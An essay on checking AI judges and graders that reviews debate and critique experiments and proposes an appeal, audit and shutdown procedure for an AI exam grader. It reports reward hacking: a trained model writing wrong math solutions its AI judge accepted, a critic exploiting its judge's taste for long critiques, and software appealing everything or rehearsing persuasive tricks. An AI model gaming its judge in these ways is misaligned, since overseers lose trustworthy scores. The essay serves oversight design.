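Two good arbitrators can read the same contract and disagree, so their rulings can't be checked the way cameras check a disputed pitch in baseball. To count errors, an organization needs a standard, such as what most of several independent experts would decide. Even then, some disputes will have no clear answer.

An AI that judges a million cases can also produce more appeals in a month than a large staff could read, whereas a baseball game has a handful of quick challenges.

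An AI judge can repeat the same mistake in every similar case, whereas an umpire's mistake usually affects one pitch. The people or models the AI judges may then learn to exploit the mistake, which is called reward hacking when it happens in training. In Kenton and colleagues' experiment, a model trained on math problems learned to write wrong solutions that its AI judge accepted, so its scores kept rising while its accuracy fell.

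Finally, the challenger may be an AI that gains from a reversal. Unlike a ballplayer, who risks losing a challenge, software can write another appeal with almost no effort, so under the threshold rule it should appeal everything. If it appealed 100,000 correct decisions and the reviewer wrongly reversed 5 percent, it would win 5,000 reversals.

The American Arbitration Association also offers a companion tool that predicts an outcome from one party's submission, according to the law firm Quinn Emanuel. A party could try several versions of its case and file the one with the best predicted outcome. The firm doesn't report anyone doing this, but it would take little effort.

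### Can AI arguments help a human reviewer?

An AI can help a reviewer by writing a critique that points out what is wrong with an answer. It can also debate another AI, with each arguing for an opposite answer and the reviewer deciding which is right. Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed debate in 2018 as a way for people to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. They expected lying convincingly to be harder than exposing a lie.

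Early results were mixed, as Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) recount in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*. In 2022, short debates about reading-comprehension questions did not clearly make judges more accurate. Debate did better in 2023 and 2024 when the debaters could quote a text the judge couldn't see, but the benefit shrank when the judge had all the evidence. Other early studies found that AI critiques helped people find flaws in summaries and code, although the AI sometimes invented problems.

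Two more recent experiments found that people judge better after hearing both sides. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) asked 507 people to choose between pairs of statements on unfamiliar subjects, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. In the basic debate condition, 41 percent chose correctly at first and 58 percent after reading a debate between two copies of an AI model. Among people who heard from a single AI adviser assigned to argue for one answer, the share choosing correctly went from 51 to 49 percent.

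Judging from the published percentages, that debate group had only about 92 people and the adviser group about 80. With so few people, a final score of 58 percent is hard to distinguish from guessing. The improvement within the debate group is better supported than its lead over the adviser group.

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) compared 448 debates about COVID-19 claims with 448 single-adviser sessions, and judges were more accurate after the debates. When the adviser argued against what a judge already believed, accuracy fell from 62.8 to 58.7 percent. Among judges who started with mainstream scientific views, it fell from 65.5 to 52.6 percent.

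An ordinary appeal is more like the single-adviser setup than the debate, because the reviewer hears the challenger's case for reversal but no defense of the machine's decision. These results suggest also giving the reviewer a short case for the original decision.

### When persuasion beats evidence

A reviewer who hears both sides can still be swayed by skilled rhetoric. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026), 369 people each read a debate about a detective story and named the culprit. In most of the debates, one side used a persuasive trick, such as needless jargon, extra length or a logical fallacy. The tricks moved verdicts an average of 8.6 percentage points toward the side using them (95 percent interval, 2.9 to 14.2 points). They worked for either side, including the one accusing an innocent suspect. The study was too small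 to show which tricks mattered.

The researchers kept only debates in which the trick had swayed at least one of six AI judges, so an average trick may have a smaller effect. But an AI that could rehearse would also keep only the arguments that worked. The researchers also left the opponent's speeches unchanged, so nobody in the debate pointed out the trick. Debate is supposed to work because an opponent can do that, and a good reply might have weakened the trick's effect.

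Showing people the AI's verdict can make them worse at catching its errors. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), people checked whether sentences were accurate. When they saw the AI's judgment with its evidence and reasoning, they did worse on the sentences it had misjudged than they did without help. A debate made no difference in that study, perhaps because people ignored it.

AI help worked better in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026). A court can issue a default judgment when someone doesn't respond to a lawsuit and the case meets certain requirements. Reviewers sometimes followed the AI's wrong recommendations, but they gained more from its correct ones. This may be because each recommendation concerned a single requirement, which is easier to check than a general verdict.

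### Critics for AI judges

Elasky and colleagues tested critiques on an AI judge, using 976 programming problems and 120 visual logic puzzles. One model proposed an answer, a critic agreed or disagreed and gave reasons, and a weaker model judged whether the answer was right. They compared this with letting the proposer defend its answer unopposed.

The critic helped in three of five pairings of models, where the judge accepted wrong answers less often, by 7 to 10 percentage points, and rejected right answers about as often as before. The critic helped only when it was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of just summarizing them. Five pairings are too few to establish a general rule. Further rounds of rebuttal after the first critique made no measurable difference.

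Kenton and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, added a critic to training. The critic received a higher reward when the judge rejected a solution, which gave it an incentive to seek reversals. The judge stayed reliable for much longer with the critic. The trained model's best accuracy was 74.7 percent with the critic, 72.6 percent without it, and 77.3 percent when the researchers trained the model on the correct answers.

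But the critic also learned to exploit the judge's preference for long critiques. In early runs without a word limit, its critiques got longer and longer, and it won on almost every problem. Limits of up to 150 words prevented this but also kept the critic from explaining complicated mistakes.

It isn't clear that a panel of AI models could replace human reviewers. Carro and colleagues found that debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy as a judge from 85 to 90 percent. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85 to 79 percent, though that drop could be due to chance. Requiring three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 to reach a consensus made their decisions worse, and copies in the minority were more likely to give up a right answer than a wrong one. In panels of different models, members in the minority were more likely to give up a wrong answer than a right one, and discussion improved the decisions of seven-member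 panels. The researchers deliberately chose judges weaker than the debaters, so these percentages don't predict how the best current models would do.

### A procedure for 10,000 reviews a month

The procedure below combines these findings with the evidence on appeals in sport, insurance and public benefits. Suppose a testing company uses an AI to pass or fail 1,000,000 written answers a month, ten from each of 100,000 students. The company can pay for 10,000 human reviews.

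Suppose also that 2 percent of the grades, or 20,000, are wrong, and that half of these errors are unfair fails and half are unfair passes. Students appeal a fifth of the unfair fails, which makes 2,000 well-founded appeals, and they file 3,000 unfounded ones. The company could divide its reviews like this.

| Use | Reviews | Wrong grades among them |
|---|---|---|
| Appeals | 5,000 | 2,000 |
| Answers the AI is unsure about | 1,000 | 300, if 30 percent are wrong |
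| Random audits | 2,000 | 40 |
| Investigating shared faults | 1,000 | Varies |
| Second opinions | 1,000 | Varies |

Appeals get the most reviews because they lead reviewers to the most errors. Even so, they reach only a tenth of all errors, about the largest share that appeals could have corrected in Michigan. Audits find few errors, but they are the only way to estimate how many the other reviews miss. If 40 of 2,000 audited grades are wrong, the 95 percent range for the overall error rate is about 1.4 to 2.6 percent. Doubling the audit would narrow that range only to about 1.6 to 2.4 percent, and the extra 2,000 reviews could correct more errors elsewhere.

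The exact split of reviews is a judgment call. After a few months, the company should shift reviews between appeals and unsure cases toward whichever turns up more errors, but keep the number of audits fixed. If it could also change the number of audits, it would be tempted to cut them first, because they correct the fewest errors.

To find uncertain cases, the company can have the AI grade each answer eight times, as Kenton and colleagues' judge did, and send the answers with the most evenly split votes to a person. The reviewer shouldn't see the votes. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) tested people on 122 questions where an AI had low confidence. Seeing the AI's two leading answers raised their accuracy by 17 points when the AI was right, but produced no clear gain when it was wrong, and those are the cases reviewers are there to catch.

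### How a reviewer handles an appeal

The reviewer first reads the student's answer and the marking rules and records a provisional grade. She then reads the appeal and a short AI-written case for the original grade. The evidence on overreliance supports this order, and the debate experiments support showing her both sides, but none of these studies tested both practices together.

Each argument can be at most 150 words and must point to a passage in the answer and the rule it meets or breaks. The word limit comes from Kenton and colleagues, who tested it on AI judges, so applying it to human reviewers is a judgment call. Elasky and colleagues' results support requiring claims that the reviewer can check. The limit doesn't apply to new evidence, such as a missing page, because new facts are often the best reason to change a decision.

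If the reviewer is unsure, two more people grade the answer separately and the majority decides. In Carro and colleagues' debate experiments, people who were at least 85 percent confident were right 75 percent of the time, compared with about 56 percent for the rest, so low confidence is a reasonable basis for seeking a second opinion. Voting after a debate raised group accuracy from 43 to 63 percent, and discussion afterward didn't raise it further. The extra reviewers should therefore vote without talking to each other.

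### Budgets for students and for software

A human always reviews a student's first appeal after each exam, however many of the student's earlier appeals have failed. A successful appeal doesn't use up this guarantee, just as a successful challenge in baseball or tennis doesn't count against the limit. After a failed appeal, the student can keep appealing, but reviewers take those appeals only when they have time, starting with students whose past appeals have succeeded most often.

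Suppose a tutoring firm's software files appeals for its customers and the firm earns a fee for each higher grade. The guaranteed appeal belongs to the student, whoever writes it. Any further appeals the software files count against the firm's own allowance, which starts at 50 failed appeals a month. After that, the allowance is 200 times the software's recent success rate.

| Success rate | Failed appeals allowed | Appeals it can expect to make |
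|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100 | 200 |
| 25% | 50 | 67 |
| 10% | 20 | 22 |
| 0% | 0 | 0 |

This allowance can reach zero because the firm isn't the person whose grade is at stake, and it can rebuild its record with the guaranteed appeals it writes for students. Evidence from sport supports limiting failed appeals instead of all appeals. Tying the limit to a record and choosing the numbers are judgment calls.

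The company also has to decide what counts as a success. If it counted every reversal, software that fooled reviewers would be allowed to appeal more often. So each month, other reviewers should regrade about 100 of the answers on which software won a reversal, without seeing the software's argument. The company would reduce the firm's success rate by the share of reversals that didn't hold up. This check uses a tenth of the second opinions, and the results from Liu and colleagues are a good reason to do it.

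Guaranteeing everyone a review is expensive. If software made appealing effortless, all 100,000 students might appeal, but the company could hear only 5,000 appeals a month. It would then have to hire more reviewers or let the AI grade fewer answers. Charging for appeals would mainly deter the students least able to afford the fee, and letting a backlog grow would repeat what happened in Michigan. Ruling out both of these options is a judgment about who should bear the burden of automation.

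### Reopening every case with the same fault

When a reviewer changes a grade, she records the likely cause. Suppose the AI ignores anything students write inside a table, and that 3,000 answers a month contain a table and 1,200 of them unfairly fail as a result. Students would appeal about 240 of those fails, so correcting only the appealed cases would leave about 960 students with the wrong grade.

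The company should start an investigation once two successful appeals share a cause. If a small fault produced an average of three successful appeals a month, a threshold of two would catch it in about 80 percent of months, and a threshold of five in fewer than 20 percent. The choice of two is a judgment, since a lower threshold also produces more false leads.

To confirm the fault, reviewers grade 100 randomly chosen answers that contain tables. If 40 of the AI's grades are wrong, when about two normally would be, the fault is almost certainly real. Engineers then repair the AI and rerun it on all 3,000 answers, and reviewers check 200 of the new grades before the company releases them. The two rounds take 300 reviews in total, so the monthly reserve of 1,000 could cover three such faults.

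The company should reopen these cases whether or not the students appealed. The evidence is strongest for this part of the procedure, because successful appeals at Facebook, in Michigan and in Australia's Robodebt scheme did not fix the underlying faults.

The company would automatically raise grades that were unfairly low but let undeserved passes stand, since students may already have relied on them. This is a judgment call, and it would be wrong for an exam that licenses surgeons.

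### When to switch the machine off

The company also needs to decide in advance what error rate would make it stop using the AI. A sensible limit is the error rate of whatever would replace it. Suppose the replacement is human graders, who misgrade 3 percent of answers when the company audits them in the same way. The company would suspend the AI if auditors found 60 or more wrong grades among the 2,000 they checked in a month.

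An audit counts a grade as wrong only if a second reviewer independently agrees, so one strict auditor can't trigger a suspension. If the AI's true error rate stayed at 2 percent, the count of wrong grades would reach 60 by chance in well under 1 percent of months. If the rate rose to 4 percent, the audit would have about a 99 percent chance of catching it in the first month. At exactly 3 percent, the count would have about an even chance of reaching 60, which matters little because the AI and the human graders would be equally accurate. Comparing the AI with the human graders who would replace it makes sense when the aim is to reduce errors, but a company could reasonably set a lower limit where mistakes do serious harm.

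Auditors should spread their checks over the month, at about 67 a day. They would normally find one or two errors a day. If an update suddenly raised the error rate to 20 percent, they would find about 13 on the first day, and the company could act without waiting for the monthly total.

An overall limit can miss a serious fault that affects few people. The 1,200 unfair fails caused by tables would add only two or three errors to the monthly audit, too few to notice. So as soon as reviewers confirm the fault, the company should also stop the AI from failing answers that contain tables, and let it keep grading the rest.

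Switching off the whole system is harder, because 10,000 human reviews can't replace 1,000,000 grades. Before launch, the company needs a fallback, such as an earlier version of the AI that passed its audits, or a contract with human graders and permission to delay results. Without a fallback, managers would face great pressure to ignore the limit when the AI reached it.

The audits must continue as long as the AI is in use, because the people and models it judges adapt to it. Kenton and colleagues' judge never changed during training, but without a critic it became steadily less reliable because the model it graded learned what it would accept.
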